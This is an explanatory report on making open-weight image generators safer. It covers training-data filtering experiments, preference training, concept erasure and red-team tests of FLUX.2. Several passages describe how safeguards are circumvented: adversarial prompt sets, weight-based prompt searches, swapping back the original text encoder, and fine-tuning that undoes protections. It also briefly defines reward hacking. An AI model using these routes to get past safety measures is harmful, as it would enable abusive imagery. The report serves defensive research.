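### The same model trained on cleaner and dirtier data

Friedrich and colleagues trained versions of PRX, an image generator with 1.2 billion parameters, on datasets with different shares of unsafe images. They started with 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge whether pictures are safe, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe. The team removed those pictures to make a clean set, and added duplicates of them to make sets with 5% and 9.6% unsafe images. They also made three smaller sets. Each model trained for the same number of steps with the same settings.

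Every model then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. The prompts consisted of 1,000 safe ones and 1,000 adversarial ones for each of nine kinds of harm. LlavaGuard evaluated the images.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Harmful output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
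| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More unsafe training images led to more harmful output, but the effect levelled off. Cutting the unsafe share of the training data from 9.6% to 5% lowered the harmful output rate by only 0.9 percentage points, while cutting it from 1.2% to zero lowered the rate by 4 points. Removing half the unsafe images from a badly contaminated collection may therefore reduce harmful output very little, because most of the reduction comes from cutting the unsafe share from a few per cent to zero.

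Because LlavaGuard both sorted the training images and classified the generated images, its biases could have produced this pattern. The team therefore scored the generated images again with three other classifiers. The rates differed between classifiers by a factor of about two, but every classifier gave the clean model the lowest rate, followed by the 1.2% model and then the 5% model.

Chance also affects training, because two models trained on the same pictures from different random starting points don't turn out the same. Friedrich and colleagues trained five models on the clean set and five on the 1.2% set, and generated five batches of pictures with each. The average rates were 17.7% and 21.8%. Individual clean models averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%, and the others between 21.6% and 22.0%, so every clean model did better than every contaminated one. (In the published results for both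 sets, the first row repeats the first column exactly, which looks like a copying error, so the true spread may be different.)

### Proportion or number?

The proportion of unsafe images in the training data, rather than their number, seems to affect how often a model produces unsafe output. The two usually rise together, but the smaller training sets help to separate them. Sets of 7.9 million and 1 million images are both 1.2% unsafe, so the larger has eight times as many unsafe images. Models trained on them have unsafe output rates of 20.6% and 21.5%, which are too close to show a real difference. When two sets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images, the rate is 20.6% if these make up 1.2% of the data and 26.2% if they make up 9.6%.

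The set of 100,000 pictures doesn't quite fit the pattern, since its rate of 23.5% is clearly higher than that of larger sets with the same proportion. The paper suggests that a set this small is not varied enough to train a good model, which may also affect safety.

The higher rate of unsafe outputs could come from more exposure to unsafe images during training, even though the number of different unsafe images was the same. Each model was trained on 256 images at each of 100,000 steps, or 25.6 million in total, counting repeats. About 310,000 of these were unsafe when unsafe images made up 1.2% of the data, and about 2.5 million when they made up 9.6%.

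To test whether the proportion of unsafe images matters more than total exposure to them, the team trained another model on data with 0.6% unsafe images for twice the usual number of steps. This doubled the model's exposure without changing the proportion, and the harmful output rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the proportion to 1.2% for the usual number of steps gave a rate of about 20.0%. These results support the researchers' view that proportion matters more, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single long training run and a subset of 4,000 prompts, on which each rate has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

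Filtering out a given fraction of the unsafe images helped about as much with 8 million pictures as with 1 million. It is unknown whether that holds for the billions of pictures used to train a commercial model. Tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters also made little difference, with rates of 16.3% on the clean set and 19.7% on the 1.2% set.

### The cost in image quality

Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. The main measure was FID, which compares the statistical features of generated and real pictures; lower scores are better. The clean model scored 28.1 and the 1.2% model 27.9, and all seven models scored between 26.3 and 28.1. There was also little change in how well the pictures matched their captions or how much people would probably like them.

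The two filters removed very different amounts, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0. Friedrich and colleagues discarded only 1.2% of their pictures, while Stability AI's cautious cut-off removed a large share of its pictures of people. The quality scores also come from ordinary captions, so they wouldn't show a decline in areas such as figure drawing or medical illustration.

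Developers can limit the drawbacks of filtering by concentrating on the kinds of image that most affect unsafe output. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 points of the 4-point rise between the clean and 1.2% models. Nudity made up 27.9% and accounted for 1.8 points. Removing the unsafe images reduced the share of pictures judged to show nudity from 4.5% to 2.7%, a fall of 40%, close to the 48% fall in exposed body parts with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Hateful pictures and self-harm did not become rarer. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but it can draw a humiliating scene using people and objects that are harmless on their own.

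### Why the clean model still fails

The clean model still produced harmful pictures for about one prompt in six, possibly because LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe training images. The researchers therefore built a stricter set, keeping a picture only if all four of their classifiers labeled it safe. This removed another 14.7% of the pictures, but the harmful output rate fell only to 13.6%.

Missed images probably explain a small part of the remaining harmful outputs. In the original clean set, at least two of the three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images. Friedrich and colleagues call this far too little to explain the output rate, but in their experiment 1.2% unsafe images raised that rate by 4 percentage points. Part of the fall to 13.6% could also come from using fewer images. When each set had 769,000 images, the stricter filter lowered the rate from 15.3% to 13.8%. Even a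 perfect filter would therefore be unlikely to bring the rate close to zero, unless all four classifiers missed the same large group of images.

When the team trained a model on 1.5 million real photographs that LlavaGuard had passed, the harmful output rate rose to 23.1%, so the use of artificial training pictures was probably not the problem. The rate was higher than for the model trained on artificial pictures with 1.2% unsafe images left in. The smaller number of pictures doesn't explain the rise, since training on a random sample half that size from the artificial set gave a rate of only 15.3%. Other image generators had made the artificial pictures, and their safeguards may already have removed some harmful material. The team trained no model on unfiltered photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much filtering helps with real ones.

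Replacing T5-Gemma, the text encoder in the main experiment, made a larger difference, especially when the team used SafeCLIP, the safety-trained version of CLIP.

| Text encoder | 1.2% unsafe images | 0% unsafe images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

With CLIP and unfiltered data as the baseline, cleaning the data lowers the harmful output rate by 3.8 points, and switching to SafeCLIP lowers it by 5.5. Doing both lowers it by 8.9, nearly the sum of the two, so each change helps even when the other is already in place. Images made with SafeCLIP scored about as well for quality as those made with CLIP.

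Friedrich and colleagues think the remaining harm comes from the model combining safe parts into unsafe scenes. A generator trained on pictures of kitchen knives, frightened faces and red paint might combine them into a stabbing, even if no training picture showed one. The results are consistent with this. When the researchers generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, about 57% of the prompts never gave a harmful picture, 40% sometimes did, and only 2% always did. For many prompts, whether the parts combine in a harmful way depends on the random starting noise.

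The team also tested whether the encoder was passing on a simple "unsafe" signal. They averaged the encoder's outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference, and removed that component from the outputs for new prompts. The harmful output rate went from 15.6% to 16.8%, a change within the margin of error. This rules out that signal, but an encoder can carry harmful meaning in more complicated ways, and the SafeCLIP results show that the encoder does influence the outcome.

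The evidence that models combine harmless ingredients into harmful scenes is indirect. The controls make several rival explanations less likely, but the team didn't test whether removing the ingredients also removed the scenes. Removing them could also limit a model without making it safer. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) reports that filtering images of children out of training data gave open-weight models no protection and made them less general.

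Some of the images still flagged as harmful may also be false alarms. The four classifiers flagged between 9.2% and 19.3% of the clean model's pictures, and without human labels it is hard to tell which rate is most accurate.

### How the mix of prompts changes the result

The overall rates above describe a test in which 90% of the prompts are adversarial. The model trained with 1.2% unsafe images produced harmful pictures for 0.9% of the safe prompts and 22.8% of the adversarial ones. If a share $a$ of the prompts is adversarial, its overall rate is

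$$r = a \times 22.8\% + (1 - a) \times 0.9\%.$$

With $a = 0.9$, this gives the published figure of 20.6%. Friedrich and colleagues compare it with the 1.2% of training images that are unsafe and describe a "17-fold amplification". The table shows how that number changes when the prompts change but the model and its training data stay the same.

| Adversarial prompts | Harmful output rate | Rate divided by unsafe training share |
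|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20.6% | 17 |
| 50% | 11.9% | 10 |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.6 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.9 |

With 1% adversarial prompts, the amplification disappears, so the factor of 17 depends as much on the test prompts as on the training data. The factor also includes harmful output that the unsafe images did not cause, since the clean model, trained without any, had a harmful output rate of 16.6%. Contamination accounts for only the difference between the two models, about 4 percentage points. This is still more than three times the share of unsafe images in the training data, but it also depends on the prompts.

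The paper concludes that ordinary users would not notice contamination. On safe prompts, the clean model produced 12 harmful pictures out of 1,000 and the 1.2% model produced 9, which fits this conclusion. But with counts this small, a difference of half a percentage point could easily go undetected, and that would matter on a service that makes millions of pictures a day.

Suppose people make a million pictures and 1% of their prompts are adversarial. The 1.2% model would produce about 2,280 harmful pictures from those 10,000 prompts, and the clean model about 1,830. Cleaning the data would prevent roughly 450 harmful pictures per million made, but most of the harmful output would remain.

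Nobody knows the right value of $a$ for open-weight models in general. It is probably low for people making illustrations or product pictures, and close to 100% for someone who downloaded a model to make sexual images. Many of the test prompts came from sites such as CivitAI, so these resemble some real requests.

### The rise across 17 open-weight models

Across the 17 published open-weight models that Friedrich and colleagues tested, the harmful output rate rose by about six points a year, but unevenly. The correlation between release date and rate was moderate (0.58, where 1 would mean that every newer model had a higher rate), so some newer models had lower rates than older ones. Rates rose fastest for hate and self-harm and stayed about level for nudity.

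More unsafe images in the training data could explain part of the trend, but probably not all of it. The trend of six points a year amounts to about 20 points between late 2022 and early 2026. In the controlled experiment, even raising the share of unsafe training images from zero to 9.6% added less than 10 points, and the researchers' fitted curve levels off at about 27%. However, the 17 models differ from PRX in many other ways, and most developers don't publish their training data, so nobody can check this directly.

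Newer models may also have higher harmful output rates because they follow prompts more closely and draw more realistically. If a model asked for a wounded soldier produces a brown smudge, the image passes the safety test, but a realistic picture of the wound would fail. When the team fine-tuned their own models on attractive, harmless pictures, the harmful output rate of every model rose, which gives some support to this explanation. Improvements in rendering text could also contribute to the rise in hateful images in particular.

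Developers' priorities may also explain why nudity has stayed level while self-harm imagery has risen, since many companies filter out sexual content but pay less attention to other categories.

The trend also relies on a single judge, LlavaGuard. If it recognises harm more easily in sharp, realistic pictures, the measured rate would rise as image quality improved, even if the share of harmful pictures stayed the same. Having people label a sample of pictures from each of the 17 models would show how much of the increase comes from the judge.

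## How do human feedback, preference training and concept erasure compare?

Training a finished generator further can make it safer, and it costs far less than cleaning the data and retraining from scratch. The result depends mostly on what the training rewards. Training on general human preferences makes pictures more attractive and closer to the prompt, but there is little reason to expect it to make them safer. Two forms of preference training designed for safety have cut the share of flagged pictures on the I2P prompts by 60% to 70%, and a recent form of concept erasure has cut it by almost 90%. Each figure comes from the team that invented the method, and all three were measured on versions of Stable Diffusion released in 2022.

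### Learning from human choices

RLHF is best known from chatbots, where it trains the language model, but it works on image generators too. The reward model learns to predict which of two pictures people will prefer for the same prompt. If $r(x, c)$ is its score for picture $x$ and prompt $c$, the usual assumption is that people prefer picture $x^+$ to picture $x^-$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

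Two pictures with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 2 points gives a chance of 88%.

The developer then trains the generator, $p_\theta$, to make pictures that score highly:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\left[r(x, c)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average score. The second measures how far the generator has drifted from its original version, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Without that penalty, the generator can learn to make pictures that score well only because of flaws in the reward model, which is called "reward hacking". Lamba and colleagues explain that training is also difficult because the reward model scores only the finished picture, so it is hard to tell how much each of the many denoising steps contributed to the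 score.

Most of this work has aimed to make images more attractive and more faithful to the prompt. One of the first studies, from 2023, focused on errors such as drawing the wrong number of objects. ImageReward, a widely used reward model, was trained on 137,000 comparisons, and HPSv2, another reward model, was trained on about 798,000 human choices. These comparisons recorded which picture people preferred for a given prompt, not whether they thought either picture should have been generated.

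When a prompt is harmful, matching the prompt conflicts with keeping the picture safe. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeDiffusion-R1* that the picture that best matches such a prompt is a harmful one, so training for a higher reward can make the generator better at producing it. They add that developers have usually addressed safety by removing unsafe material from the training prompts or, for ImageReward, from the data used to train the reward model. The generator then isn't trained to handle harmful requests safely. *FlowAWR* (2026), which introduces another reward-based training method, also warns that higher reward scores don't by themselves ensure safe pictures. Developers have to deliberately choose a reward that targets safety, as *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) did for over-sexualised images.

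### How reward models score harmful pictures

The CERTH study tested five open-weight models without filters. Giakoumoglou and colleagues scored the harmful pictures with two of these reward models, ImageReward and HPS version 2.1. The table gives the average ImageReward scores, where higher is better.

| Model | Ordinary captions | Gore prompts | Sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbsoluteReality | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
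| Juggernaut-XL | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| SDXL | 0.20 | 0.49 | −0.04 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Gore scored higher than ordinary news scenes for all five models, and only sexual content scored significantly lower for all five. Results for hate speech, stereotypes and self-harm varied by model. HPS v2.1 did not penalize even sexual content. Its average score was higher for harmful prompts than for ordinary captions in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and harm, and only slightly lower in the other.

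These scores don't show that ImageReward favours gore, because the prompts differed. News captions are full of names and dates that no picture can show, while each gore prompt described one vivid scene. Even the real news photographs scored only 0.11 when paired with their own captions. The low scores for sexual content are also hard to interpret. People found sexual content in fewer than half of the pictures they rated from those prompts, so the models may have lost points for not drawing what the prompts described. Or ImageReward may be unreliable on sexual images because its training data had none.

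Still, training a generator on gory prompts with either of these rewards would not necessarily make its pictures tamer.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO can do without a reward model because the generator that maximises the RLHF objective above has a known form:

$$p^*(x \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)} \, p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c) \, e^{r(x, c)/\beta}.$$

In words, the ideal generator starts from the original model's probability for each picture and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the picture's score. The number $Z(c)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

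$$r(x, c) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \beta \log Z(c).$$

A picture's score therefore depends on how much more likely the ideal generator is to make it than the original was. If we put this into the formula for human choices, $Z(c)$ cancels out, because both pictures have the same prompt. Training then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+ \mid c)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^- \mid c)}\right]\right),$$

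which falls as the preferred picture becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, both compared with the original model.

For a diffusion model, the probability of a whole picture is too hard to compute. Researchers instead add noise to the picture and measure the network's error, $\ell$, in predicting that noise. A small error roughly corresponds to a high probability, so the signs flip:

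$$-\log \sigma\left(-\beta \left[\left(\ell_\theta(x^+) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^+)\right) - \left(\ell_\theta(x^-) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x^-)\right)\right]\right).$$

At the start of training, the two networks are identical, so the terms in the square brackets cancel and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the new network's error then falls by 0.1 on the preferred picture and rises by 0.1 on the rejected one, the expression in the brackets equals −0.2. With $\beta = 10$, the loss drops to about 0.13.

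Researchers first used preference training to make pictures more appealing. Lamba and colleagues describe a version of SDXL trained on more than 851,000 human comparisons, which followed prompts better and produced better-looking pictures than the original. The formula doesn't depend on why one picture is preferred, so a developer can use it for safety by supplying different pairs of pictures.

### AlignGuard

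*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built its training pairs without asking people to compare pictures. The team started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm. A language model wrote prompts for each concept, then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. The image generator generated a picture from each version. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts with matching pictures, of which the team used 15,690 for training.

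The generator is trained to prefer the safe picture for both the harmful prompt and the safe prompt. Training on the harmful prompt should make it draw a similar scene without the harm, and training on the safe prompt helps it keep following ordinary requests. Without the training on safe prompts, the harmful output rate on the team's own test prompts was 16% instead of 7%, and pictures matched ordinary captions less well. When the team used a plain black picture as the preferred answer to harmful prompts, the rate was 21%.

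Liu and colleagues trained a separate LoRA for each of the seven categories, then merged them into one. To decide what to keep in the merge, they ran 100 harmful prompts through each LoRA and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For each position in the merged LoRA, they kept the neuron from the LoRA that most often had the strongest response there. The merged LoRA had harmful output rates of 4% to 9%, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single LoRA trained on all seven categories at once.

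The table shows the share of pictures flagged before and after. The last two columns use prompts that real users wrote and that were not in the training data. Unsafe Diffusion is a set of 932 prompts.

| Model | Team's own test prompts | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 7% | 36% → 11% | 52% → 16% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 12% | 35% → 12% | 55% → 17% |
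| SDXL | 49% → 9% | 31% → 8% | 47% → 11% |

These are large reductions, and some are close to the lowest rate the test could measure. The test combined two classifiers, Q16 and NudeNet, which together flagged 6% of pictures made from ordinary captions. A score of 7% could therefore mean that almost no harmful pictures remained, or that the classifiers missed those that did. People would have to check a sample to find out.

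Training also took little compute, at about two hours on one graphics processor for each Stable Diffusion LoRA, or roughly 14 hours for all seven. Image quality on ordinary captions fell slightly for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the FID score (lower is better) rose from 69.8 to 71.0, and somewhat more for SDXL, from 68.9 to 75.2.

The method's main weakness is its labels. It assumes that the picture from the harmful prompt is the worse one in each pair, but the judge flagged only 43% of pictures made from the team's harmful prompts. The judge may have missed some harmful pictures among the others. From the rest, the generator was probably learning to avoid harmless pictures. Human safety ratings could have removed those pairs, but would have cost much more.

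For an open-weight release, the developer has to merge the LoRA into the main weights before publishing them, because users can leave out a separate file.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

DPO learns from a fixed set of pictures, which may stop resembling the generator's output as it changes. The method in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, published in May 2026, instead trains online, meaning that the generator keeps making new pictures during training and learns from their scores. For each prompt it makes a group of pictures, and each picture's score becomes an "advantage",

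$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation. Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This approach is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

Kumar and colleagues took their scores from HPSv2, which turns the prompt and the picture into lists of numbers, $z_T$ and $z_I$, and measures how closely they point in the same direction. To stop this score from rewarding harmful pictures, they averaged the numbers for a set of safe descriptions, subtracted the average for a set of unsafe ones, and so obtained a "safety direction", $v$. If a prompt points away from safety, they shift it before scoring the picture:

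$$r = z_I \cdot \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\lVert z_T + \alpha v \rVert}, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

In a made-up example, each vector has two numbers instead of hundreds. The first stands for the subject of the picture and the second for safety, so $v = (0, 1)$. A harmful prompt is $(0.8, -0.6)$, a harmful picture that matches it exactly is also $(0.8, -0.6)$, and a safe picture of the same subject is $(1, 0)$. Without the shift, the harmful picture scores 1.0 and the safe one 0.8. The shift changes the prompt to about $(0.99, -0.12)$, which lowers the harmful picture's score to 0.87 and raises the safe one's to 0.99.

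The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 ordinary prompts, then tested it on I2P. According to the paper's abstract, inappropriate content fell from 48.9% to 18.07% of pictures, and the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet detected fell from 646 to 15. These two results came from different models.

| Model | Inappropriate pictures | Exposed parts, all | Breasts, genitals and buttocks |
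|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.9% | 646 | 304 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 18.1% | 31 | 4 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, "Unsafe Anchor" version | 33.4% | 15 | 3 |

The main version is clearly better. The other has fewer detections only because the total includes feet, bellies and armpits, and the two are practically equal on the body parts that matter most.

Although the harmful training prompts covered only nudity, the share of inappropriate pictures also fell for violence prompts, from 46.3% to 17.3%. The team considers this evidence that the safety direction generalises. Training also changed the pictures made from ordinary captions, raising FID from 37.4 to 52.3, which the team attributes mainly to training on generated pictures. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions, improved from 42.1% to 47.8%, but the ordinary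 training prompts resembled that test. When the model was trained with only the nudity prompts, the gain was about two points.

It is hard to say whether this method is better than AlignGuard. Kumar and colleagues report an overall rate of 19.8% for AlignGuard, which they call Safe-DPO, but that figure may be a mistake. It is lower than the rates they give for five individual categories, which range from 20.7% to 33.3%, and they give no rates for hate or shocking content.

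SafeDiffusion-R1 doesn't use human safety ratings either. HPSv2 was trained on people's choices of which picture they liked, and the safety direction came from written descriptions. So neither team has tested what most people would understand by "human feedback for safety", where people compare pictures and choose the less harmful one. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also dates from 2022, so the results may not carry over to generators with a different design.

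### Steering and concept erasure

Preference training makes a generator more likely to produce one picture than another. Steering and concept erasure push it away from a named concept, and their best-known versions use nearly the same calculation.

Safe Latent Diffusion, the steering method of Schramowski and colleagues, works while the picture forms. At each step the network predicts the noise three times: with no prompt, with the user's prompt $c$, and with a written description $u$ of unsafe content. The program combines the predictions as

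$$\epsilon(x_t) + g\left[\left(\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\right) - \mu\left(\epsilon(x_t, u) - \epsilon(x_t)\right)\right].$$

The first difference points towards what the user asked for, and the second towards unsafe content. The program follows the first with strength $g$ and subtracts some of the second. The factor $\mu$ is zero wherever the picture isn't heading towards unsafe content, so harmless pictures should change little.

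Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, builds a similar subtraction into the weights. A frozen copy of the original network supplies the target, and the team trains the new network so that, when the prompt names the unwanted concept $u$, it predicts

$$\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - \eta\left(\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t, u) - \epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t)\right).$$

After ESD training, naming the concept in a prompt steers the image away from it, with a strength set by $\eta$. Unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, ESD has no separate step that users can skip.

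Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPSD-Erase*, argue that methods like ESD train the network on the wrong unfinished pictures. Many of them use pictures that the original model would pass through on the way to a result. Once the weights change, the network takes a different path and meets unfinished pictures that it never trained on, where the erasure may not hold. Their method, from November 2026, lets the network being trained generate from the harmful prompt $u$ and saves the unfinished picture $x_j$ at every step. A frozen copy of the original then shows what it would do next from the same point if the prompt were a safe one, $s$. Training minimises the gap between the two next steps:

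$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert f_\theta(x_j, u) - f_{\text{ref}}(x_j, s) \right\rVert^2.$$

The team mixes in ordinary prompts, for which the network must keep doing what the original did.

The papers introducing the three newer methods all compare them with Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD on I2P. The table gives the share of pictures flagged across all seven harm categories.

| Tested by | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | ESD | Team's own method |
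|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 36% | 19% | 25% | 11% (AlignGuard) |
| Kumar and colleagues | 48.9% | 33.7% | 32.8% | 18.1% (SafeDiffusion-R1) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 35.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% | 4.0% (OPSD-Erase) |

Each team got the best results from its own method, as we'd expect whether or not that method is really the best. Comparing the two older methods, Safe Latent Diffusion and ESD, is more useful because no team had a stake in which did better. Safe Latent Diffusion did better than ESD in the first test, roughly the same in the second and clearly worse in the third. ESD removed about a third of the flagged pictures in the first two tests and two thirds in the last. The teams used different judges and settings, and may have told ESD to erase different concepts. For example, Liu and colleagues gave ESD only the seven category names, because the older methods broke down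 when used to remove all 723 concepts, but they trained AlignGuard on thousands of detailed prompts and pictures.

The newer methods are probably better than the two older ones, since they lead by a wide margin in every test. But the evidence isn't enough to rank the newer methods against each other, and the 4.0% in the last row doesn't mean that OPSD-Erase is nearly three times as safe as AlignGuard.

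Zheng and colleagues also tested Z-Image, a newer generator that, like FLUX, learns the direction from noise to picture. OPSD-Erase cut its flagged share on I2P from 12.2% to 4.1%, but also lowered its GenEval score from 61.2 to 55.2. A version of ESD adapted to Z-Image cut the flagged share to 1.3%, but the GenEval score fell to 14.5, which suggests that the model was safer mainly because it could no longer draw what people asked for. When the team erased only sexual content, OPSD-Erase reduced the flagged share on the I2P prompts used for that test from 10.6% to 1.1%, and GenEval fell by only about two points.

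### Results under adversarial prompts

People who want harmful pictures will reword a request that fails, and other wording may still produce an erased concept. The next table shows results from Zheng and colleagues for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The last three columns show results for published sets of adversarial prompts. MACE is an erasure method from 2024 that can remove many concepts at once.

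| Method | I2P | MMA | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 34.7% | 79.0% | 83.4% | 59.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 17.3% | 64.3% | 63.6% | 34.2% |
| ESD | 31.2% | 58.5% | 82.7% | 50.6% |
| MACE | 7.1% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 10.1% |
| OPSD-Erase | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

Safe Latent Diffusion halved the rate on I2P but cut it by less than a fifth on MMA. ESD made almost no difference on P4D. MACE and OPSD-Erase did much better. OPSD-Erase scored zero, but the percentages in that column imply a set of only 79 prompts. Even with a perfect judge, a zero on 79 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7%.

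AlignGuard also resisted adversarial prompts fairly well. Across the four attack methods Liu and colleagues used, the rate was 43% to 67% for the unprotected model, 21% to 43% with ESD, and 7% to 12% with AlignGuard.

ESD's results again differ widely between studies. On P4D prompts, it reduced the attack success rate from 86.4% to 26.1% in *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), but by less than one point in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The two teams may have used different versions of ESD or different selections of prompts. Both studies found Safe Latent Diffusion weak against adversarial prompts. In *TEA*, the attack success rate across the three adversarial sets averaged 82.3% with Safe Latent Diffusion and 92.6% with no safeguard.

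*SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) compared these methods with filtering the training data, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 as the example of a model trained on filtered images. It measured how much of the nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4's images each approach removed. On I2P prompts, filtered data removed 78%, Safe Latent Diffusion 74% and ESD 87%. On three adversarial sets, filtered data removed 55% to 79%, Safe Latent Diffusion 60% to 67%, and ESD 68% to 85%. By this measure, filtering the data worked about as well as Safe Latent Diffusion, and ESD worked somewhat better than either.

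TEA and SafeText retrain only the text encoder. TEA trains a second network to distinguish the encoder's outputs for sexual prompts from its outputs for harmless versions of them, and trains the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. Training takes five seconds on 250 pairs of prompts. Across the three adversarial prompt sets, TEA reduced the average attack success rate to 1.1% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 42.8% to 7.5% on the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. SafeText removed at least 98% of the nudity on every set of prompts.

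Farashah and colleagues also prove a limit on how often their method can fail:

$$R_{\text{sexual}} \le R_{\text{harmless}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d.$$

Here $R$ is the rate of sexual pictures for each kind of prompt, and $d$ measures how well the best available classifier can distinguish the two kinds using the encoder's output. If no classifier can, $d$ is zero and sexual prompts are no more likely to produce sexual pictures than harmless ones. But this applies only to prompts like those used to measure $d$. Adversarial prompts are designed to be different, so only testing can show whether the model is protected against them.

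On an open-weight model, users can also undo either method by putting the original encoder back. Encoders transfer easily between models: the ones Farashah and colleagues trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also protected FLUX.1-dev without further training. Their method therefore suits a company that hosts a model better than one that releases it. Changes to the image network, as in ESD, OPSD-Erase and AlignGuard, are harder to undo. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies this approach to newer generators, storing each erased concept as a LoRA, and reports lower attack success rates than ESD and MACE.

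Published prompt sets also can't measure how well a model resists an attacker who adapts to it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use them to search for prompts that work. GLoCE, another erasure method, let through 3.1% on average when Farashah and colleagues used the published sets, but 38% under an automated attack that could use the weights. TEA let through 4% under the same attack. The OPSD-Erase results in the table come from fixed prompts, so a similar search might raise them. Zheng and colleagues also assume that nobody retrains the model, because further training can in principle restore an erased concept.

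### Black Forest Labs' tests of FLUX.2

The best evidence from a developer comes from Black Forest Labs, which trained the five open-weight versions of FLUX.2 to resist requests for nonconsensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The company says it suppressed certain concepts through several rounds of "targeted fine-tuning", but doesn't say whether it used preference training, concept erasure or something else. It had an outside firm, Cinder, test the models at several stages before release, and presumably paid for the work, although its announcement doesn't mention payment. Black Forest Labs also chose which rival models Cinder would test and published the results itself.

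Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some for generating new pictures and others for altering uploaded photographs. The prompts included both open and disguised requests. People classified the results, which avoids the problems with NudeNet and Q16.

The fine-tuned models had 77% to 98% fewer vulnerabilities than earlier versions of the same models, and less than a tenth as many as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The small "klein" models, which the company expects people to run at home most often, did best.

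All of these results are relative to the most vulnerable model tested, HunyuanImage 3.0. The company's chart gives no failure rate for that model, so readers can't tell how often any of the models failed. A model with a tenth as many failures would fail on 5% of the prompts if HunyuanImage 3.0 failed on half of them, but on only 0.2% if HunyuanImage 3.0 failed on 2%. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because Cinder tested models that can both create and edit pictures on both tasks, and the others on only one.

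The fall of 77% to 98% may somewhat overstate the effect of the safety training. Black Forest Labs used the results from early versions to improve its later fine-tuning, so the final models were in effect tuned for this kind of test. Some of the models also went through distillation, which makes a model smaller or faster, between the first test and the last. The company doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of the safety training.

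Despite these limits, reductions this large are encouraging because the tests used recent models and human labels, and covered the two kinds of abuse that matter most for open-weight generators. But the tests covered only the weights as released, not copies that someone has fine-tuned or combined with a LoRA. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to be harder to bypass this way than those of other models, but it has published no measurements to support that.

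## How much safety survives when users fine-tune the model?

Fine-tuning has undone most of the built-in safeguards researchers have tried it on, and even harmless fine-tuning removes part of the benefit of clean training data. Some newer methods make a model harder to retrain, but the published tests are small.

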